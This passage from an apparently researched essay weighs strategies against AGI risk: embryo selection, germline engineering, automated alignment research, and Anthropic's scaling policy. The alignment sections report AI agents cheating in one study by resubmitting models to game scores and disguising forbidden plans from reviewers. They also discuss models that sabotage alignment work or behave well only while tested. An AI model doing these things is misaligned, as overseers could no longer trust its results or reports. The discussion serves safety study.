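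A score like this can raise the average without reliably identifying the best embryo. The higher-scoring of two siblings would be the more intelligent only about 64 per cent of the time. The National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could accurately determine which embryo would be the smartest, and Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called this kind of screening unproven and advised against using it in clinics. Nucleus tested its score on siblings of European ancestry, using one British reasoning test, so the score may work less well for other families. No child selected with it is old enough to take an IQ test.

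For AGI, the effect on very high scores matters more than the effect on the average. Suppose a couple's children would have an average IQ of 130. Without selection, about one in 430 would reach 160, the average for the clones described above. Selecting from ten embryos would raise this to about one in 200 on the *Cell* estimate, or one in 95 on Nucleus's. If thousands of gifted couples did this, there would be more brilliant people in the 2050s, but few would exceed the range that already exists.

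### Methods that aim beyond the present human range

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as tsvibt, wants a much larger change. He used to work on alignment and came to think that people now alive are not smart enough to solve it in time. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) compares several ways to reach his goal of many people 7 standard deviations above the mean, a level expected in about one person in a trillion.

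| Method | What it involves | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Simulating a scanned human brain on a computer | Partial success could itself produce a dangerous AGI |
| Editing adult brains | Delivering gene editors to brain cells | Many genes have done their work by adulthood; +2 or +3 at best |
| Brain interfaces | Linking brain regions, or two brains, by electrodes | Implants make under 10,000 connections, and over a million may be necessary |
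| Transplanted neurons | Growing brain cells and adding them surgically | Nobody can yet grow good enough cells |
| Germline engineering | Making a baby from a cell with a chosen genome | The cell lacks the chemical state that an embryo needs |

He favours germline engineering because researchers only have to find which genetic variants go with high IQ among living people, without understanding how a brain works. The available genetic score explained more than 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, so its correlation with IQ was about a third. If a laboratory could produce a cell whose score was 10 standard deviations above average, the resulting child's expected IQ would be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points, above average. Selecting among ten embryos would produce a much smaller gain, but a laboratory might reach such a score by editing many variants in a stem cell, or by repeatedly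 shuffling the chromosomes of cells in a dish and keeping the best result each time.

That would still leave the average child well short of +7. Because children would still vary, about one in 20,000 would reach it, or about 50 in a million births. Starting from gifted parents or using a better score would improve the odds. These estimates extrapolate a pattern found among ordinary people to a range where nobody has any measurements.

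Benson-Tilsen calls the chemical state of the cell the main bottleneck. Sperm and eggs carry marks on their DNA that control which genes an embryo uses and when, and a cell grown in a dish has the wrong marks. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter who runs a gene-editing company described a promising technique for turning stem cells into embryos. The commenter said its developer couldn't find $4 million to test it on primates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to spend $2–4 million on all kinds of human enhancement in 2026, according to *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), so the primate tests could have used up the whole round.

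The same commenter calculated that combining the variants people already carry would give a predicted IQ of about 1,700. The number is so large because the favourable effects of some 20,000 variants add up, whereas in a real population they mostly cancel out. He doesn't think such a person could live, and suspects that even an IQ of 300 would require other changes to the body. He cites chickens, which breeders have made 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. Those chickens are often unhealthy, which he blames on the breeders' priorities, and he thinks parents would choose differently. Another participant, who had experienced psychosis, feared that a much more powerful mind might suffer in ways nobody can foresee, a risk the child can't consent to.

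Embryo editing also faces stronger legal barriers than embryo selection. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018, went to prison for the work. Since 2015 the US Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

### When the children would start work

A child conceived in 2027 using methods that exist now will turn 22, a normal age to begin research, in about 2050. A prodigy might start at 17 or 20, between 2045 and 2048. The head of the gene-editing company guessed that strong germline engineering was five to eight years away. If that is right counting from 2027, the first people born through it will begin research at 22 between 2055 and 2058.

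How much this delay matters depends on the forecast. The table below gives rough chances that AGI will arrive after 2050. Ord's figure is an interpolation between his median and his upper limit. Benson-Tilsen's comes from *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), which gives his median as about 2075. The last column applies the earlier comparison between slow and quick projects, assuming quick work is worth three times as much if AGI comes early.

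| Forecaster | Chance that AGI comes after 2050 | How many times as much good the slow project must do |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 10% | 28 |
| Ord | about a third | 7 |
| Benson-Tilsen | about 80% | 1.75 |

Benson-Tilsen accepts the arithmetic in *FAQ*, his 2026 reply to people who think AGI is coming too soon for germline work to help, and calls such work "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years. He doubts that it will, because he thinks AI systems mostly copy skills from human data and are still poor at forming new concepts. The Riemann proof is some evidence against this, since there was no human proof to copy.

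He also argues that the work is valuable even on fairly short timelines. Suppose that AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, that its arrival means disaster, and that enhanced people would make the world safe in year 50. Bringing this forward to year 40 lowers the risk by

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.052,

or about 5 percentage points. At 10 per cent a year the gain is about 1 point, which is still 10,000 microdooms. But the calculation assumes that enhanced people are certain to succeed. If their chance is one in ten, the gains fall to 0.5 and 0.1 points, and they belong to everyone whose work brought the date forward by ten years.

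In the same reply he asks whether a newcomer would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up human enhancement. If returns are logarithmic, the third person adds as much as the 3,000th even if the smaller field can do only a thousandth as much good in total. This probably exaggerates how neglected enhancement is, because geneticists, fertility doctors and stem-cell biologists already do much of the necessary research for medical reasons, and a newcomer who joins them would be far from the third person in the field. Benson-Tilsen points to this research when he argues that the technology is feasible.

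His stronger argument is that if each funder believes AGI is coming soon and pays only for the projects at the top of its own list, slow projects get nothing, even if everyone agrees that they deserve a small share. A reader of *New cause area*, his March 2026 post on enhancement, accepted enhancement as a hedge, provided that everyone could have access to the technology. Someone who had researched enhancement for a few years replied to Benson-Tilsen's survey that he had switched to alignment because he thought there was nowhere near enough time for enhancement.

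Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop them. Without such a project, he expects developing them to take decades too, because each attempt could take a year or more to produce a result, and animal tests can't show whether a treatment makes people better at philosophy.

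### Whether cleverer people would make AGI safer

More gifted people could also bring AGI sooner. By Todd's figures, far more people work on speeding up AI than on making it safe. If enhanced people divided in the same proportions, both groups would grow by the same percentage. Safety researchers would be no more likely to solve their problem before AGI arrived, and they would have less time to do it. Enhancement therefore improves their chances only if it helps safety more than capabilities.

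In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen gives reasons to think that raising human intelligence would reduce the risk from AGI. Building an AI that does good takes more understanding than building one that does harm, so extra intelligence should help the harder task more. Cleverer developers might see the danger for themselves, and would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people plainly more able than they are. If human scientists were curing diseases quickly, there would also be less reason to gamble on AGI. He also argues that hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would reduce the risk, and it would be a coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so raising it probably helps.

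Someone could reject the first step of that test. Benson-Tilsen expects AGI late because he thinks it needs several deep new ideas, which only a few great thinkers can supply. If he is right, a programme that produces thousands of such thinkers would remove the obstacle he is relying on to delay AGI.

He takes this possibility seriously in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), a list of ways that enhancement might backfire. Theoretical AI research would speed up most because it depends most on difficult ideas, while regulation would speed up less because it depends on patient explanation and negotiation, often by officials too old to benefit. AI companies could also outbid everyone else for the smartest graduates. He rejects the proposal to enhance only people who will work on safety, which he considers impractical and unfair.

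Parents cannot currently select for good character. The gene-editing commenter hopes for supergeniuses who are more altruistic than average, but admits that the genetics of personality involves many interactions and that understanding it would take much larger studies.

### Enhancement during a halt

Most supporters therefore want enhancement together with a halt to AGI development. Yudkowsky has suggested enhancement as a main way out of the AGI problem once people have gained some time. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website for his and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that enhanced humans would be easier to trust than machines because they would have ordinary human motives and other people could mostly follow their reasoning. The hope is that people one or two steps beyond Einstein could solve alignment on the first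 try.

A critic on LessWrong asked how someone with an IQ of 200 could control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. Another participant answered that the person wouldn't need to control the AI if they could design it to want what people want. Nobody knows whether such a person could do this. They would be born with a better mind than today's researchers, but the AI they had to understand would surpass them by more than they surpassed those researchers.

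The halt would have to last 29 years if AI research would otherwise be fully automated in 2031, Greenblatt's median estimate, and enhanced researchers start work in 2050 and need ten years. If the halt had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, the chance of it lasting that long would be 56 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance of collapse each year, it would be only 23 per cent. Having the researchers ready a year earlier shortens the necessary halt by a year, which is why Benson-Tilsen considers this almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year.

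Enhanced people might speed up theoretical research, which a halt aimed at large computing centres would not stop because the research needs only ordinary computers. One commenter also feared that decades of enforced restraint could let dictatorships spread and use existing surveillance technology to become permanent. The gene-editing commenter saw no sign of such a trend and thought that AGI aligned with its owners was more likely to lead to a world dictatorship.

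Some participants doubted that enhancement would be needed during a halt. They argued that alignment is a young field with a small budget, and that ordinary researchers might solve it given another 30 years. Embryo selection and germline research would then be insurance in case they failed. The gene-editing commenter still thinks people working on alignment now are the most likely to solve it, but he doesn't want a halt to begin before anyone has planned how to use the time.

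## Alignment research by people and by AI systems

Alignment research could make AGI safer without a long halt or a new generation of geniuses, but only if four things happen. Researchers have to find a method that gives an AI system the aims its makers intend. The method has to keep working in systems more capable than the ones they tested it on. It has to be ready before anyone builds such systems, and the developers who build them have to use it. If each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, the chance that research prevents an otherwise certain catastrophe is the product of the four probabilities. The invented figures below show how far apart two people's estimates can be.

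| Step | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find a method | 80% | 20% |
| It works on more capable systems | 70% | 10% |
| It is ready in time | 70% | 30% |
| The developers who matter use it | 80% | 50% |
| All four | 31% | 0.3% |

The last row is S in the earlier formula, the share of the risk that the whole effort could remove. The optimist's figure is about 100 times the pessimist's. Their largest disagreement, a factor of seven, is over whether a method will carry over to more capable systems. Optimists expect AGI to resemble today's models closely enough that today's methods will need only gradual improvement. Yudkowsky expects something worse, and in 2021 he knew of no approach that would probably work. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he imagines an AGI that grows more powerful whenever somebody adds computers, and a long period in which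 it isn't aligned well enough for anyone to add them safely.

A pessimist may still value the research almost as highly as an optimist does. Suppose a programme raises the second probability by ten points, to 80 per cent for the optimist and 20 per cent for the pessimist. This adds 4.5 points to the optimist's product and 0.3 to the pessimist's. But if the optimist thinks catastrophe is 10 per cent likely without the research and the pessimist thinks it is 90 per cent likely, the programme lowers the total risk by 0.45 points by the optimist's estimate and 0.27 by the pessimist's.

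Speed also matters if a method has to be ready before AI research is fully automated. On Greenblatt's forecast, a method finished in September 2028 has a 75 per cent chance of being in time, and one finished in March 2031 has a 50 per cent chance. Finishing two and a half years sooner therefore raises the whole product by half. Todd wants researchers to work towards this deadline because the AI systems of that time will build and align the next generation.

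### Training, testing and looking inside models

The most direct approach is to train a model to behave as intended, for instance by showing it good answers or marking the better of two. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that had received only a little alignment training. They asked Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, to create the training data. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the early version's score to 65 per cent in simulated conversations that test for ten kinds of misbehaviour. The released version, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scores 72 per cent.

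One published recipe for an open model uses about 300,000 pairs of answers, so 2,400 examples is very few. Developers are more likely to adopt a method that needs so little data. But Sonnet chose the data by looking at scores for the same ten failures, so the result is weak evidence about any others. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvement lasts through heavy further training on other tasks, which is where people worried about AGI expect unintended aims to arise.

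Tests for deception are a second line of work. A model that says something false may be mistaken, so a test has to measure what the model believes as well as what it says. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a small open model, Gemma-2-2B, to stop stating what it knew to be false under pressure. The agents worked against several tests at once. The best method also reduced deception on a test the agents had never seen, in conversations with an automated interviewer, and in a model 4.5 times as large. Training against a single test didn't produce a general improvement.

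The scoring rewards breadth too. For each test, the score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of all n shares. High scores are hard to get because one poor result pulls the whole score down. If a method closes 40 per cent of the gap on three tests and none of it on a fourth, the ordinary average is 30 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. In two sets of runs, the complete system reduced sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's mistaken belief, by closing 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

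Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could in principle reveal a deception that no conversation would expose. One more modest use so far is helping models refuse harmful requests. A 2024 study found that a single direction in a language model's internal activity largely determines whether it refuses a request. When Chen and colleagues' agents tried to make a small model refuse harmful requests, they combined ordinary safety training with edits to this direction. The requests were disguised by a string of text designed to confuse the model, a role-play, or a rewording. The agents' best method also helped on a test they hadn't seen. Researchers can check whether they have found the right direction because they know what a refusal looks like, but they can't check a claim to have read a model's true aims in the same way, because nobody has a list of those aims to compare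 it with.

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman finds current alignment practice too weak. According to Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026), he describes it roughly as asking a model to be good, checking whether it is, and stopping there if it stays good for long enough. He would prefer procedures under which a model can't carry out certain operations until some other condition holds, though he admits this is much easier said than done.

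### Paying outstanding people to switch fields

Tsimerman won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced the same day that he was leaving mathematics to work on AI safety. People worried about AGI had talked for years about attracting such people with money. The fullest proposal is Colbourn's *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (2023), which suggests inviting top mathematicians, programmers and scientists to spend a year on alignment for perhaps $5 million each, starting with a two-week retreat. Unlike a prize, the salary wouldn't depend on results.

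Five million dollars is small relative to the stakes, but it could instead pay for ordinary research. Chen and colleagues paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour, or about $300,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours. A fellow on $5 million would have to achieve as much as about 17 of them to justify the expense. That isn't absurd if a few people account for most of the progress, as Yudkowsky and the Pareto calculation both suggest, but those people are hard to find.

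Yudkowsky rejected the idea anyway. He argued that famous geniuses mostly come from fields where it quickly becomes clear whether an idea is right, and that they may do much worse without that feedback. He also argued that they wouldn't know where the real difficulties in alignment lie, and that the funders couldn't tell their good work from their bad. Colbourn's answer is to let leading alignment researchers choose whom to invite, and to find out whether it works by trying it. This addresses how to choose people, but someone still has to judge their work, and the researchers able to do that have little time.

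It is also unclear whether money would attract top mathematicians, since many already earn enough and turn down better-paid work. Colbourn replies that few have seriously considered what they could do with tens of millions, such as founding their own institute. The precedents are mixed. Huawei recruited four Fields medallists, but they continued with research close to what they had done before. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that only a sufficiently absorbing technical problem would draw him to alignment, then joined OpenAI after people asked him directly what it would take and the company made a serious offer.

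Nobody tried the proposal itself. Colbourn approached people and organisations privately, but none was willing to run it. By the time he published in March 2023, he thought it was too late for such a plan to be the best option, and he prioritised a worldwide moratorium.

Tsimerman's move is the closest thing to a test so far, and large salaries seem to have played little part in it. He first accepted a job at OpenAI. BetaKit reports in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* that he thought an AI laboratory was the best place to work on safety, and that Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared the appointment to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager. Woit notes in *Requiem for a Field?* that OpenAI pays far more than even the universities that compete for Fields medallists. But in September Tsimerman and Andrew Critch instead founded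 a non-profit, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Jackson writes in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that it is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science and physics for a first research term in January 2027. Its first $10 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That would pay for two of Colbourn's fellows for a year, or for 30 people at about $330,000 each, including all other costs.

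AI has also made mathematics less attractive to the people Colbourn wanted. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that Tsimerman expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and has stopped taking graduate students because the career he would be training them for may not exist. Other mathematicians who agree may need less persuading than they did in 2023. Tsimerman hopes to prove that complicated systems of AI agents won't act in unintended ways, but if his forecast is right, AI will soon be better than mathematicians at finding such proofs. A mathematician who joins in 2027 would then be useful mainly for deciding what to prove, and Yudkowsky doubts that a prize in another field shows someone can do that.

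### Letting AI systems do the research

If AI can soon do most intellectual work, it could do alignment research too. Human researchers at a company would work with an AI system they have good reason to trust to align a slightly more capable one. That system would help align the next, and so on up to superintelligence. Todd thinks this may be the only way to finish in time if alignment is too hard for people. He wants safety organisations to secure money, computing power and access to models in advance, so they can use them at very short notice when progress accelerates.

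Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that part of the plan already works. Each experiment covers one failure, such as deception, sycophancy or power seeking. Four AI agents first survey the research. Five more, all running Opus 4.8, then propose training methods in parallel. Each agent describes its method in a short paper before it sees any result, trains a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and submits it for scoring. The agents can read one another's results and continue for up to 48 hours. Separate AI monitors reject methods that use test data or imitate a stronger model. The evaluator also disqualifies any method that clearly makes the small model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

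The agents reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety (two and a half years on average) and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

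The comparison was uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct one. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, and might have done much better with a second attempt. The agents chose the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact, so the agents had very little to beat.

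The cost comparison is harder to dismiss. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips that train the small models, so an hour of a researcher's time costs as much as 37 hours of an agent's. The agents also did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 that started from a person's idea.

Most of what the agents produced was not new. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the small model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on work from 2023. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, test results were as good or better. In open-ended conversations, however, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

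By contrast, AI agents did poorly in one test of research without an agreed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Opus 4.8, one agent per paper. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and a separate budget for chips. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

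The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix one software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Twelve of the study's authors had made predictions beforehand, and nearly all who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The agents' judgement was poor. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The agent planned to explore three approaches for up to 48 hours, but settled on one after five hours. The other question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agent tried six signals, including some from the model's internal workings, and when they failed it decided that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen,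 who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same faults. But they studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. AI companies have since released several stronger models, which may not have the same faults.

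The same model succeeded in one study and failed in the other, so its general ability can't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' agents could use a score to check within an hour or so whether an idea worked, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

How much AI can speed up alignment therefore depends on how much of the work has a reliable score. Suppose the remaining research would take people ten years, that half of it has such a score, and that AI does that half 100 times faster. The total falls to

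5 + 5 / 100 = 5.05 years.

An AI 1,000 times faster would save only about two more weeks. If nine-tenths of the work had a score, the total would be about 13 months. Chen and colleagues suspect that capability research has the advantage here because feedback is easier to get. If nine-tenths of capability research has a score and only half of alignment research does, automation would speed up both but leave alignment further behind. Todd is more hopeful about part of this because he thinks the shortage in alignment is rapidly becoming one of engineering and operations, work that Kirgis and colleagues' agents did well.

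### Stronger systems, and work that people can't check

A method that works on today's models may fail on AGI. Chen and colleagues developed most of their methods on models with two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and confirmed them on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also ran agents for a week each on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten failures together. These results are encouraging, but pessimists worry less about size than about a system that can recognise a test and has a reason to behave well until it is over. In the runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model more likely to notice that it was in a test, which would remove the obvious cases.

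Defenders of the plan reply that each system only has to align one slightly more capable than itself, so no method has to work across a large gap in capability. Most of the agents' methods also used answers that the small model had produced itself, rather than copying a stronger model. This matters because the most advanced system in the world has no stronger model to learn from.

But the risk of failure accumulates with each handover from one system to the next. If each handover has a 95 per cent chance of success, ten in a row have a 60 per cent chance. At 99 per cent each, the figure is 90 per cent. A later system might correct an earlier mistake, though a misaligned one might not report it. Experiments will also get slower, because some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Researchers could run 144 half-hour tests, one after another, in the time a three-day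 test takes.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that automating alignment research could fail. The first AI system given the work might already be misaligned and sabotage it. People and AI together might find no solution, but they would know this and could stop. Or the research might look convincing but contain serious mistakes that nobody notices. Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on this last possibility, which could happen even if the AI intends no harm. They argue that alignment depends on many questions without clear answers, and that people and AI may overlook the same errors when working on them.

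Suppose that half of all proposed methods are sound, and that reviewers approve 95 per cent of the sound ones and 40 per cent of the flawed ones. An approved method is then sound with probability

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.70.

A second, independent review of the same quality raises the figure from 70 to 85 per cent. If the second reviewer makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 70 per cent, but the people in charge feel safer because they have two approvals. A company runs this risk when it uses copies of one model both to do research and to check it.

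Kirgis and colleagues' study gives some evidence of how well AI can check research. An AI reviewer found many of the faults that human experts later found, and it never recommended accepting either paper. But it mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Because both papers were bad, the study doesn't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

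Deliberate cheating was rare. Chen and colleagues' monitors caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheats became a reported result. However, Opus 4.8, the model that most of the agents were running, made the final decision on whether an agent had cheated, and Chen and colleagues say that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by their agents, which dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, but these agents had no score to inflate.

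The best reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that people should give AI only work they can check. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly for this reason, and suggest that people build the tests, agents search for methods and people refine the results. This division of labour seems sensible for known failures, but people would still have to think of the failures that nobody has built a test for yet, and a pessimist expects one of those to cause the catastrophe.

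### Whether safety research speeds up AI

Safety research can also bring AGI closer. Two faults on Chen and colleagues' list of ten are inventing facts and obeying instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. A model without these faults is safer but also easier to sell, and more sales pay for more chips and research. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano and others developed partly as alignment research and OpenAI later used to make ChatGPT. Colbourn also saw a significant risk that brilliant recruits to alignment research would unintentionally make AI more capable.

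Automated research adds a further risk, because a system that improves safety scores could improve other scores too. Chen and colleagues have published their code, but this probably adds little to that risk, since Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents already improve the training of language models, with some agents beating human experts.

Most safety work would have to speed up AI a great deal to do more harm than good. By Todd's count, 100,000 people work directly on AI progress. If 30 safety researchers contributed as much to that progress as 30 average members of this group, a year of their work would bring AGI forward by about 2.6 hours. If losing a month of preparation raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, losing those hours adds about 4 microdooms. The same 30 people avert about 170 microdooms in the logarithmic model of a field of 3,000.

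Averages may again mislead, because a single team's discovery that brought AGI forward by three months would add 3,000 microdooms, as many as 18 ordinary teams avert. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how often safety research produces something as commercially useful as human feedback was, and how much later somebody else would have found it. Companies have strong reasons to fix faults that annoy customers, so they would probably have made many of these discoveries soon anyway. In that case the safety researchers did little harm or good.

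Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping their results private, as Yudkowsky wanted, or by choosing topics with less commercial value, such as tests for deception or ways to monitor an untrustworthy system. Either choice makes the last of the four steps harder, because developers are slower to adopt a safety method that they have never heard of, or that only costs them money, than one that improves their product.

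## Building a safety-minded company at the frontier

A safety method is useless if the developers of the strongest models ignore it, so some people who fear AGI have decided to become those developers. They assume that somebody will build AGI whatever they do, and they want it to be somebody careful. A careful company can experiment on the strongest models, set standards that its rivals copy, and warn governments with the authority of a developer.

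Dario Amodei has made this case for Anthropic in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, while building it too fast would be reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how one company could make everyone's models safer. It publishes its safety techniques, and others adopt them. Its good practices attract talented staff, so rivals competing for them have to match those practices. Its reports on risk help the public supervise the industry. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

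His evidence comes partly from hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that some candidates praise the practice only to get the job, which would mislead the other companies about what attracts staff.

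### What has to be true

The company has to lower the risk by more than its extra speed raises it. Let f be the probability that it builds AGI before anyone else. Let R be the risk of catastrophe if a rival gets there first, r the risk if the company does, and g the amount by which its example lowers the risk from rivals. Then

reduction in risk = f × (R − r) + (1 − f) × g.

If the company brings AGI forward by t months, and each lost month of preparation adds c to the risk, it does more good than harm only if its other effects reduce the risk by more than t × c.

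Suppose f is 25 per cent, R is 20 per cent, r is 16 per cent and g is 1 percentage point. The reduction is then 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 percentage points. The table shows how many months of acceleration would cancel it, and what happens under two less favourable assumptions.

| Assumption | Reduction in risk (points) | Months that cancel it if c = 0.1 points | Months that cancel it if c = 0.5 points |
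|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.75 | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| A careless rival soon follows, so it doesn't matter who is first | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Competition makes the company as careless as its rivals | 0.75 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

The second row is close to Yudkowsky's view, and only the improvement in rivals counts there. In the third row, r rises to equal R, although rivals still copy the company's better practices.

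These figures are invented, and t is especially hard to estimate. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If the leader had never existed, AGI might therefore come only a few months later. But a strong competitor also makes everyone else work faster and raise more money, and nobody has measured that effect.

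The narrow gap supports the argument in that a careful company adds little speed directly, but it also leaves the company little time to be careful. A company with a three-month lead can pause for only three months before losing it, and Bensinger estimates that a careful project might need up to two years longer than a reckless one.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit lab whose founders planned to share their research widely. It still describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said the idea of an "open AI" sounded to him like the worst possible strategy. He wanted research to be kept secret, and said he would think better of the company if it renamed itself ClosedAI and fired everyone who believed in the original mission.

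Former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic, which they meant to be more careful. Yudkowsky thought more highly of Anthropic than of OpenAI, but doubted that it wanted to do anything with AI except make the existing kind of model larger. Critics of the approach can point out that people worried about AGI started OpenAI, some of them became dissatisfied and started Anthropic, and the two companies now compete to build the strongest model.

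Amodei admits part of the charge, writing that Anthropic can do more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, but that leading also accelerates the field. He adds that the Race to the Top still works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. thezvi takes this as a reason not to lead. In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and it induces its rivals to do both. That is a bad trade-off if, as he believes, the safety standards at the "top" are still woefully inadequate.

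METR found that Anthropic has sped up. This doesn't show how much sooner AGI will arrive because of Anthropic, since its rivals may have accelerated too.

Anthropic tries not to speed up other developers. It told METR that it had made its redactions partly because the information could accelerate them. McCandlish, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, argued that publishing the information would give rivals a roadmap. If he is right, the redactions keep t down. They also weaken one of Amodei's three mechanisms, because the public can't supervise work that is hidden from it.

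### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards at higher levels of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment was the clearest evidence that Anthropic would give up its position in the race when safety required it.

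Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) says the policy had made it develop better filters against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it switched on the full set of safeguards for that level in May 2025. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such policies.

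Other parts had failed. Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available before such trials finish. Governments had also moved slowly. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody can currently protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

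The new policy therefore has two lists. The first contains the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do. The second, more ambitious list contains those it thinks would manage the risk adequately if the whole industry adopted them. Anthropic also publishes nonbinding safety goals, on which it will grade itself, and a report every three to six months that must address the gap between its current measures and the second list. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report.

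Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected people to be upset that the company was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast". He points out that the company was never fully bound, since it could always revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw important commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions by 8 July, compared with three in the first 20 months.

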